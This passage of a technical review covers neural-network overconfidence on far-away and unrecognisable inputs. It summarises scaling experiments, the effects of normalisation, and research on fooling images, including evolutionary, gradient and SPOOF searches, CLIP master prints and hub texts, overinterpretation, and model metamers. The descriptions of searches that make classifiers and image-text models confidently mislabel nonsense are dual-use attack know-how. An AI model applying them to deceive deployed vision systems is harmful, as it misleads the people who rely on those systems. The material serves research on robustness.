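In their experiments on a two-dimensional dataset, a standard group of networks had large open-ended areas of constant certainty. These areas were less apparent in a group whose training encouraged its members to differ. Bayesian networks, which average over many possible weights, have a similar limitation. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), their confidence can converge to a constant that is below 1 but does not necessarily correspond to equal probabilities for all classes.

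### How far is far enough

Hein and colleagues measured how far an input must be scaled before a network becomes confident, which their theorem does not specify. They generated images of uniform noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor, starting from 1, that brought a network's confidence to 99.9%. They repeated this 10,000 times for each network, using a LeNet for MNIST and ResNets for the other three datasets. All the networks were trained with weight decay, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

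They then clipped each enlarged image to the valid range, from 0 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. The third column below is calculated from the median factor. It gives the share of uniform noise values that the factor pushes above 1 and that clipping then sets to 1.

| Training images | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Values pushed above 1 | Above 95% confidence after return to valid range |
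|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The scaling factors needed to reach certainty are small compared with the infinite distances in the theorem. On MNIST, noise 1.5 times as bright as usual was typically enough. Networks trained with a special method that lowers confidence on noise could still become certain at larger factors.

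*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme test on five datasets. One version multiplied uniform noise by 10,000, and the other moved noise images 10,000 units in a random direction. For each network, the researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images. With standard training, these thresholds also accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the far-away inputs, on average. The results for random directions confirm that the effect does not depend on scaling from zero.

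The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded. If values run from 0 to 1, an image whose brightest value is 0.1 can be scaled up tenfold and remain valid, but uniform noise already has values close to 1 and can hardly be scaled up at all.

The theorem doesn't predict the results in the last column of the table, because returning an enlarged image to the valid range takes it off the ray. For the three colour datasets, most values in the resulting images are at full brightness, with scattered darker ones. The pixel range limits how far these images can be from the training data, but the networks were still almost always confident about them.

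### Inputs that are strange without being far away

Other experiments found that confidence often falls as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied this on eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Some test inputs were artificially altered, such as rotated digits, and others differed naturally, such as sketches given to a network trained on photographs. They measured how different the inputs were by training a small model to tell them apart from the training data.

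The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant prediction, which is the best a network could make without using its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples, so the probabilities are uniform if all classes are equally common.

Kang and colleagues explain the pattern by the weights in later layers, which respond mainly to a limited set of directions that the intermediate values for training inputs tend to share. The values for unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The logits then depend mostly on the network's constants, which the researchers found were enough to produce nearly the best prediction that ignores the input. They also found exceptions, including adversarial examples.

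This evidence is compatible with the theorem because it concerns a different kind of distance. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers ReLU networks without constants, on inputs of length at most 1. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the logits. Suppose an unfamiliar input produces a gap of 0.1 between the logits of two classes, which gives 52.5% confidence. Multiplying the input by 100 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. A network can therefore give suitably low confidence on a strange picture and near-total confidence when every value in that picture is 100 times larger.

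### Other activation functions

Many recent networks, including most transformers, use smoother functions instead of ReLU. One of the most common is GELU(t) = t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t. GELU networks have no exactly flat pieces, so the proof does not directly cover them. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results would extend to these networks.

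Far from zero, however, GELU and ReLU are almost equal. GELU(5) is about 4.999999 and GELU(−5) is about −0.000001. Ziomek and colleagues prove that GELU and a similar function, Swish, approach ReLU when their inputs are scaled up.

Asymptotic overconfidence extends to GELU networks without normalisation if their ReLU versions meet the conditions of the theorem. GELU and ReLU never differ by more than about 0.17, so replacing every GELU with a ReLU directly changes each unit by at most 0.17. Later layers multiply these changes by fixed weights, so the logits change by at most a constant, however far away the input is. The gaps in the ReLU version grow without limit, so the gaps in the GELU version do too.

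Measurements agree with this. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks of different sizes to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 of them grew without limit in both directions. In the remaining network, every hidden unit had a positive input weight, so all the units switched off far to the left and the output returned to a constant, as it does on the left side of the one-input ReLU network.

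The older activation functions sigmoid and tanh level off at fixed values, so a network that uses them has bounded logits. In Rocha and colleagues' experiment, a sigmoid network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is only 9 at the edge of the training range. Bounded logits rule out absolute certainty but can still allow very high confidence. If the last hidden layer has 100 tanh units and the weights for two classes differ by 0.2 on each, the gap between their logits can reach 20, which gives the less likely class a probability of about two in a billion.

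### What normalisation changes

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which keep intermediate values within a convenient range. The two main types have very different effects on far-away inputs.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's value using its mean and standard deviation over a group of training examples. After training, the network uses saved averages of these, so the layer multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed constants. This step is also affine, so the network remains piecewise affine. Rashid and colleagues point out that batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not on inputs arbitrarily far away. They tested WideResNets, which normally include batch normalisation, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and these networks failed almost completely.

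Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, computes its statistics afresh for each input. It takes a vector z of intermediate values, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

new zⱼ = (zⱼ − μ) / σ

Layer normalisation turns both (1, 2, 3) and (1000, 2000, 3000) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), which removes the difference in scale. Later layers receive only bounded values and can produce only bounded logits. Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows without limit. A network whose logits all pass through layer normalisation therefore cannot be asymptotically overconfident.

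Ziomek and colleagues obtained a related result for networks that predict numbers. They studied the limit in which a network's layers become infinitely wide, because the whole training process can then be described mathematically. Without layer normalisation, the trained networks' output, averaged over the random weights from which training starts, grows without bound for some training sets. Adding a single layer normalisation step anywhere in a fully connected network keeps this average bounded for every training set.

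Their experiments with ordinary networks were consistent with this. They trained networks on proteins with small surface areas and tested them on proteins with larger surface areas. Networks with layer normalisation accounted for about 50% of the variation in the quantity they were predicting, compared with 31% for those without it. The researchers caution that bounded predictions can still be wrong.

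The guarantee also depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues constructed a network with layer normalisation whose outputs can be arbitrarily large even when its weights minimise the training loss. The infinite-width result therefore relies on gradient descent not reaching such weights.

A bound can also be too large to be useful. The infinite-width theorem's bound is proportional to the number of training examples. For a training set the size of MNIST's, it is at least 60,000 if the largest target value is 1. Ziomek and colleagues note that their bound covers the worst case and may be far from typical.

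The same is true of classifiers. The squares of a normalised vector's entries add up to the number of entries, so a vector with 768 entries has length √768, or about 27.7. If this vector feeds directly into the logits and the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 27.7, plus any difference between the two classes' constants. If one class led each of 999 others by that much, the others would share a probability of less than one in a billion. Half that lead would give 99.9% confidence. In practice, layer normalisation usually also multiplies each entry by a learned number, which can raise the limit further.

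Along a ray, the confidence of such a network generally levels off at a value that depends on the ray's direction, and nothing in the normalisation formula moves this value towards equal confidence in every class. The limit also has little effect on inputs with valid pixel values, because it still allows near certainty for them. ViT-B/16, a transformer that uses layer normalisation and vectors of 768 entries, confidently labelled pictures that were almost entirely black.

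## Searching for images that fool a classifier

The best-known examples of confident labels on unnatural inputs come from searches that alter a picture step by step to raise a network's confidence, though some classifiers also give confident labels to unaltered noise. Nguyen and colleagues called the results of their search "fooling images" because people cannot recognise them but a classifier labels them with high confidence. The researchers had hoped to produce recognisable pictures of each class.

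### An archive with one image per class

Their program was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a collection of candidates through random changes and selection. It kept an archive with one place for each class, holding the image that had scored highest for that class so far. Starting from random images, it repeated four steps:

1. Pick an image at random from the archive.
2. Make a copy with random changes, called mutations.
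3. Run the copy through the network to get a probability for every class.
4. For each class, put the copy in the archive if it scores higher than the image already there.

One copy can become the best image for several labels at once, so an image descended from the best "lizard" can become the best "dog". The program uses only the network's output, so it would also work on a classifier whose weights are secret.

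### Raw pixels, pattern generators and gradients

Nguyen and colleagues gave the program two ways to represent a picture. One, the direct encoding, stores every pixel value as a separate number, so each 256 × 256 colour image they used with ImageNet takes 196,608 numbers. The numbers start as random noise, and each has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation. This chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting pictures look like static.

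The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position (x, y) and outputs its colour. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole picture. Its units compute simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, which makes the left half of a picture mirror the right, and a sine of y repeats a pattern from top to bottom. Mutations change the CPPN's weights, connections and functions, so one mutation can alter the whole picture in a regular way.

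CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, people had used them to breed recognisable pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked, and an ImageNet network's top label for a picture was often related to the name its breeder had given it. So if a search with CPPNs produced only unrecognisable pictures, the encoding's limits would not be enough to explain the result.

A third method, gradient ascent, does need the network's weights. It repeatedly moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the probability of a chosen class, an adjustment that Goodfellow and colleagues made to noise only once. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of the ImageNet images, added very faint noise, and continued until the network reached 99.99% confidence.

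### What the searches found

Within 50 generations, the direct encoding had produced unrecognisable images for each digit that a LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN images contained more strokes and regular shapes, but they were no easier to recognise, and the LeNet labelled them with the same confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a training set larger than MNIST might prevent the problem, so they repeated the searches on a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. With raw pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

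For comparison, the network's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 real test photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A confidence threshold that accepted half of the correctly labelled photographs would also have accepted the CPPN images for about half the classes.

The CPPN search did worst on cats and dogs, which make up a large share of ImageNet's classes. One explanation the researchers offered is that the network learned these animals better because it was trained on more pictures of them. The other is that softmax makes closely related classes compete. To be labeled a Japanese spaniel with high confidence, an image must score well for that breed and badly for the similar Blenheim spaniel. If two breeds tie, neither can exceed 50%. If the second explanation is right, low confidence in any one breed would not mean that the network had detected nonsense, because it might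 still give nearly all its probability to dogs.

### Transfer to other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images exploit quirks of a single network's training. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then gave each network the CPPN images evolved to fool the other.

| Networks | Same top label from both | Same label, with at least 99% confidence from both |
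|---|---|---|
| Two MNIST networks | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Two ImageNet networks | 64.4% | 6.1% |

If the second ImageNet network had picked labels at random, it would have matched the first only 0.1% of the time, so the two had clearly learned to respond to some of the same patterns. Extreme confidence transferred much less often than labels did. Labels also transferred less often between networks of different designs. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's on 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

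These low rates suggest averaging several networks' predictions as a defence, but a search can target the average too. The researchers ran such a search against the mean prediction of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with at least 90% mean confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median confidence across all classes was 65.2%. Since no network can give more than 100%, a mean of 90% requires at least 70% from each of the three. However, the test was less demanding than it sounds because CaffeNet's design differs only slightly from AlexNet's.

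### The size of a class's region

Separate runs often produced quite different images for the same class. This fits the explanation Nguyen and colleagues favoured, that the region a classifier assigns to a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. Such variety would be surprising if only a few isolated points received high confidence.

The explanation is hard to test directly because nobody can list every possible picture of a motorcycle. *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) uses a problem in which the complete list is known. Its examples come from Avida, a simulated world of small computer programs, some of which can copy themselves. An earlier exhaustive search of the about 5.43 trillion possible nine-instruction programs had found exactly 36,171 viable replicators.

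Gupta and Adami trained a small network to distinguish replicators from randomly chosen programs. It was 99.97% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each, and mislabelled two of the 3,618 random programs as replicators. At that rate, it would mislabel about 3 billion of all possible programs as replicators, or some 80,000 for each real one. An estimate based on two errors is rough, but even if the true number were a tenth of that, real replicators would be a tiny fraction of the programs the network labels as replicators.

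They then searched for programs that the network would label as replicators. They changed one instruction at a time and kept each change that raised the network's confidence. Its average confidence was almost zero for the randomly chosen starting programs, 83% after 50 trials, and 100% after 150. None of the final programs could replicate, although most were only three or four instructions away from one that could.

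The same experiment also shows the importance of guiding the search. When the search accepted every change, whether or not it helped, the highest confidence it found in 300 trials averaged 19% from random starting programs and 29% from programs that repeated a single instruction. Most random programs got confidence near zero, yet a short guided search always reached certainty. A successful search proves that confidently mislabelled inputs exist and, if it is short, that they are easy to reach, but not that a typical random input gets a confident label.

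Gupta and Adami repeated the search on six other kinds of classifier. Logistic regression, which has purely linear scores, and a small transformer both reached 100% confidence on non-replicators. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, was the hardest to fool. Its average confidence was 41% or 75%, depending on the starting programs, and the search sometimes found real replicators. They nevertheless concluded that all machine-learning methods share the vulnerability, a broad claim given that they tested seven classifiers on one artificial problem.

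### Newer networks and a simpler search

Better networks were already overtaking AlexNet when the original experiments appeared, so in December 2025 Gupta and colleagues tested whether those networks had the same problem. They reran both evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer from 2020). On AlexNet, the original settings gave a median confidence of 90.81% with CPPNs and 25.89% with raw pixels, close to the earlier results.

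They also ran longer searches and introduced a simpler method called SPOOF. It starts from a black image and repeatedly makes small random changes, keeping only those that raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. It doesn't need an archive or access to the network's weights. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Search | Images tried per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
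|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Raw pixels, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Raw pixels, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

Extending the raw-pixel search raised AlexNet's median confidence from about 26% to almost 100%, so the 2014 figure was low because the search had stopped too early. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a proposed repair works, since a longer or different search might still succeed.

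SPOOF's images differed from plain black in only 2.35% of the picture for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. An earlier method that changed a few pixels of a blank image had failed on ImageNet. SPOOF's images are sparse partly because the search tries only 50,000 small changes, which can affect at most a third of an image's 150,528 values, and discards most of those changes. Running SPOOF for all 1,000 classes took between 12 minutes and 1.7 hours on a modern graphics processor, while the extended CPPN searches took more than 70 hours.

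SPOOF's mean confidence was 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, far below the medians, so the search must have ended well below 100% confidence for a minority of classes. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, so few if any classes had this problem.

By most measures the transformer was the easiest network to fool. SPOOF raised its median confidence to 95% after only 13,700 trials per class. ResNet-50 was generally the hardest, particularly when the search started from noise, but SPOOF still reached a higher median on it than on AlexNet. Searches that started from a black image did best, those from white were somewhat slower, and those from random pixels did worst. The comparison included only one transformer, so it is impossible to tell whether its weakness came from its architecture or its training.

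Gupta and colleagues did not test newer or larger networks, or systems that can decline to answer. The closest they came was retraining the same three networks with an extra class for fooling images, and SPOOF still fooled all three. Their results show that the problem persisted in networks developed after AlexNet, but not how a 2026 system with a reject option would respond to the same images.

### Larger networks and images with recognisable shapes

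In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a related search on four ImageNet classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to photographs. The two largest, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, have nearly 200 million parameters, more than twice as many as ViT-B/16.

The researchers searched through the pictures an image generator could make, rather than changing pixels, to find ones on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier might give a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. People's answers matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time, and matched the classifiers' predictions between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

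The four scores had to average 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and each answer therefore matched exactly one of them. The experiment could show whether one classifier was consistently closer to people than the others, and none was. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

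These pictures contain object-like shapes, so they are not fooling images in the usual sense. Reznik and colleagues chose them because they consider fooling images a less direct test of whether a classifier draws the boundaries between classes where people do. Their reason is that training never requires a classifier to tell any class from arbitrary patterns. They also point out that adversarial training constrains a network only in a small neighbourhood around each natural image. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, searches for images that two adversarially trained networks classified differently often produced patterns that people could not recognise. There is therefore little reason to expect adversarial training to protect against fooling images.

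### Fooling images for image-text models

CLIP and similar models can compare an image with any caption, so they do not need a fixed list of classes. CLIP converts the image and the caption into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the image and caption are unrelated. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores can all be low at once, so a system built on CLIP could in principle reject an image that matches none of its captions.

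A score threshold can reject some unadjusted noise. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) scored ten famous paintings and a random noise image against the paintings' titles. The paintings scored about 0.3 with their own titles, and the noise scored below 0.2 with all ten, so a threshold between these values would have rejected the noise. The scores that Salvatore and colleagues reported for white noise show that the margin can be narrower for vague descriptions.

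Freiberger and colleagues used gradient ascent to find one image that matched all ten titles, repeatedly raising whichever score was lowest. The image was unrecognisable, but it scored at least 0.54 with every title, far more than any of the real paintings. Any threshold low enough to accept the *Mona Lisa* would also accept this image.

A single image made to match 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real test photographs of those classes and an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. An image from a slower search that did not use the model's weights outscored 97.92% of the photographs in the targeted classes. Two later image-text models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

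Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness largely to the "modality gap". CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors occupy separate parts of the space, so even a good match scores only about 0.3. This leaves a wide range of higher scores that a search can reach but photographs normally do not. To test this explanation, they shifted the two groups of vectors towards each other. The existing fooling images then outscored only 1% to 3% of the photographs in the targeted classes, but images from new searches against the adjusted model outscored 39% to 63%. Closing part of the gap therefore helped, but much less than the results with the old images suggested.

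A recognisable image can also match too many captions. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) slightly altered an ordinary picture so that it became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions. The most frequently matched unaltered image was the top result for 102.

Text can fool a model in the same way. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for a single string of text that would match as many photographs as possible. For one CLIP model, the result was a jumble of words, word fragments and symbols that began "today color photo". They repeated the search for ten models of this type. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, each model's string scored higher on average than the captions people had written for the individual pictures. On a second collection, not used in the search, the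 strings for five of the ten models still scored higher than the human captions.

A search for high-scoring images can find recognisable pictures as well as nonsense, depending partly on how it builds them. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used gradient ascent to match pictures to descriptions such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland. Changing the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. They then built each picture as a sum of layers, ranging from a single block of colour to a full grid of 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together. With small random shifts and some added noise during the search, this produced recognisable scenes from the same kind of model, without training in image generation.

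Nguyen and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect in 2014, when blurring and similar constraints made their gradient-ascent images more recognisable and slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. But a search may not find familiar objects even when the encoding can draw them. CPPNs mostly produced unrecognisable images when a classifier guided the selection, although they had drawn recognisable pictures with people choosing.

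## What the classifier responds to in an unrecognisable image

Nguyen and colleagues found signs that a classifier labels a meaningless picture "baseball" because the picture contains something that distinguishes photographs of baseballs from other photographs, rather than by accident. Their evolved baseball image has red stitching on a white background, and their remote control image has a grid of buttons. The starfish image combines the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Among the MNIST images, those labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. People would not have guessed the labels, but they could often see a connection once told.

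### Parts without the whole

Training rewards a network for finding whatever separates one class from the others. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and red stitching on white appears in 90% of baseball photographs and in one in 100,000 photographs of anything else. About 98.9% of the photographs with such stitching then show a baseball. A network that responded to the stitching alone could be highly confident about these photographs and almost always right. Checking for a complete ball as well would barely reduce the loss on them. Roundness by itself would help much less, because oranges and ping-pong balls are round too.

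A search for high confidence therefore only has to produce a feature that separates one class from the others. A class can have several such features, which would explain why separate runs found different images for the same class. Within a run, Nguyen and colleagues' program tended to find similar images for closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard or three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

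Many of the evolved images repeat one pattern. The pattern-generating networks that produced them (CPPNs) tend to create repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies to test whether they raised the classifier's confidence. Erasing them lowered its confidence slightly in many images. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should be less confident when an image shows far more buttons than a real one has.

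A copy can contribute a lot even if erasing it lowers confidence only slightly. Suppose there are two classes and each patch of stitching widens the gap between their logits by 2. Erasing one of five patches lowers confidence only from 99.995% to 99.97%, although one patch alone would give 88.1%.

### Confident labels from a few real pixels

Fooling images come from a search, so they may contain patterns that no photograph has. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) looked for similar behaviour in unaltered pixels of real photographs. The paper uses "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

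Their method searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the network's confidence above a threshold. It replaces the other pixels one at a time with the dataset's average value, each time choosing the pixel whose replacement lowers confidence least. For ImageNet, they used a faster version that replaces pixels in batches.

On CIFAR-10, three networks needed less than 5% of an image on average, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, to stay at least 99% confident. Four people classified 100 such images, each with 5% of its pixels left, and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown whole images. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour explains the small advantage over guessing, since blue hints at an airplane, a ship or a bird.

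On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light.

These results might only show that the networks were overconfident, so Carter and colleagues tested whether the selected pixels carried information about the classes. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 training image and tested them on the selected 5% of new images. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

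| Network | Accuracy with whole images | With selected 5% | With random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77.5% for the version trained on whole images. Carter and colleagues concluded that the patterns are valid statistics of the datasets, which a network can learn and apply to new images.

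The way the pixels were selected may explain part of this result. For each test image, the original network selected the pixels that best supported its own prediction, which was usually right. The arrangement of the remaining pixels could therefore reveal that prediction to the new network. The random pixels don't have this problem, and they still allowed about 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. Scattered pixels therefore do contain information about the class, but perhaps less than the middle column suggests.

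Different networks also relied on different pixels. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but three other networks trained on whole images, including another ResNet18, were only 26% to 29% accurate on them. An adversarially trained network also overinterpreted images. Averaging several networks and training with randomly missing pixels both made the necessary subsets larger, and probably made the networks rely on more meaningful content.

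### Can people guess the label?

If fooling images contain visible features of a class, people should be able to guess their labels. Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures, and asked them to guess what they were. Most of the experiments on fooling images used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN images, and each recruited 200 people.

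In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random label from another image. In the second, they chose between the machine's two highest-ranked labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. In two more, they chose from all 48 labels, and in one of these the question was just "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. In the last, they saw eight images resembling television static and picked the one that best matched a label, with five photographs of the class to help them.

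Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
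| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The two measures give very different results with 48 labels. Guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches out of 48 counted as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing even if they had been blindfolded. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the machine on half the images, and on 21 of the images agreement was no better than chance.

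Agreement of 10% is about five times the chance rate. The machine's label was also among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. So the disagreement is mainly about what people were responding to. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that a few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, depict their class, and that for many others people used colour or outline to rule out unsuitable labels.

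They tested this by changing the answer options for ten of the images. When the three wrong options were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong options shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For an orange curve that the classifier had labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The classifier had all these labels available and was still more than 99% confident.

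Agreement also depended on the image. When the researchers switched to other images evolved for the same ten classes, choosing those that people had rated least like the class, agreement fell below chance, even with random wrong options. Agreement was at chance for MNIST images made from raw pixels and for static that the researchers made by gradient ascent against AlexNet and ResNet-18. It was not significantly above chance for any individual gradient-made image.

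Another experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had given the same label with high confidence. People chose that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, and less often than chance when they were similar. The second result was partly due to the design, because the researchers based the similar options on labels that other people had suggested for the same images. Random options exaggerate how well the machine's label fits, while hand-picked ones may understate it. Still, the fall from 49.8% to 28.5% shows that the features people could see usually fitted several classes, while the network assigned almost all its confidence to one.

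### Model metamers

A fooling image only has to produce the right output. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made images, which they called model metamers, that also match a photograph inside the network. They recorded the values that a photograph produced at a chosen layer, then adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same values there. Later layers receive only these values, so their outputs for the two images are nearly the same, and the network gives both images the same label.

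Participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised most of those made from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. But their accuracy was close to chance on metamers made from the last layers of ten standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Two speech-recognition networks also gave similar results with sounds.

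Metamers show that, by its late layers, a network has discarded most of the information that would distinguish a photograph from something unrecognisable. The problem therefore begins before softmax, and a better rule for turning logits into probabilities could not restore that information.

Much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across many networks, people could usually recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images.

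Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted a single image to match a photograph's internal activations in several convolutional networks at once. The resulting metamers were recognisable even when matched at late layers, but metamers made with groups of standard transformers were not. The study judged recognisability with classifiers and image-quality formulas rather than human participants.

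Reznik and colleagues also found a mixture of individual and shared errors in their experiment with pairs of disagreeing classifiers. The four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time on images made to exploit them, but 65% to 72% of the time on images made to exploit the others. Predictions based on other people's answers still did better. The 17 classifiers not used to make the images agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

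Classifiers and people also differ on images that nobody designed to fool a particular classifier. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated series of pictures that gradually change from one concept to another. The classifiers switched labels at different points from people.

### Signal, noise and artefact

Some patterns that people cannot understand help to classify real photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", which predict labels well but are fragile. Networks they trained only on adversarial images could classify ordinary photographs. Removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate.

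In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that such features are not just noise in one training set, because they also help classify new images. But a useful pattern may still be an artefact of the way a method processes its input, rather than a property of the object. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably indicates where a light source is, but its shape depends partly on the lens and is not present in the scene.

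Buckner also gives an example from mathematics, where adding smooth waves together to approximate a sudden jump produces an overshoot beside the jump. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height. An artefact can therefore be reliable evidence for some questions even when it is misleading for others.

According to Buckner, a feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. These contrasts may matter for mating. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on its purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

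Buckner proposes telling the cases apart by tracing each kind of feature to the design choices that produce it, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and testing whether changing the feature has useful effects in the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports a check of the second kind across four approaches to training. Non-robust features from networks trained with labels were largely useless to networks trained without labels, which suggests that many of these features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

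Other evidence suggests that networks sometimes use real information that people miss. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports 5,044 CIFAR-10 test photographs on which all the networks agreed but people did not. Most of the networks were wrong on only eight of these, although some of the disagreement among people may come from careless answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that small adversarial changes also affect human judgements, so people may respond weakly to patterns they do not consciously notice.

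### Right feature, wrong object

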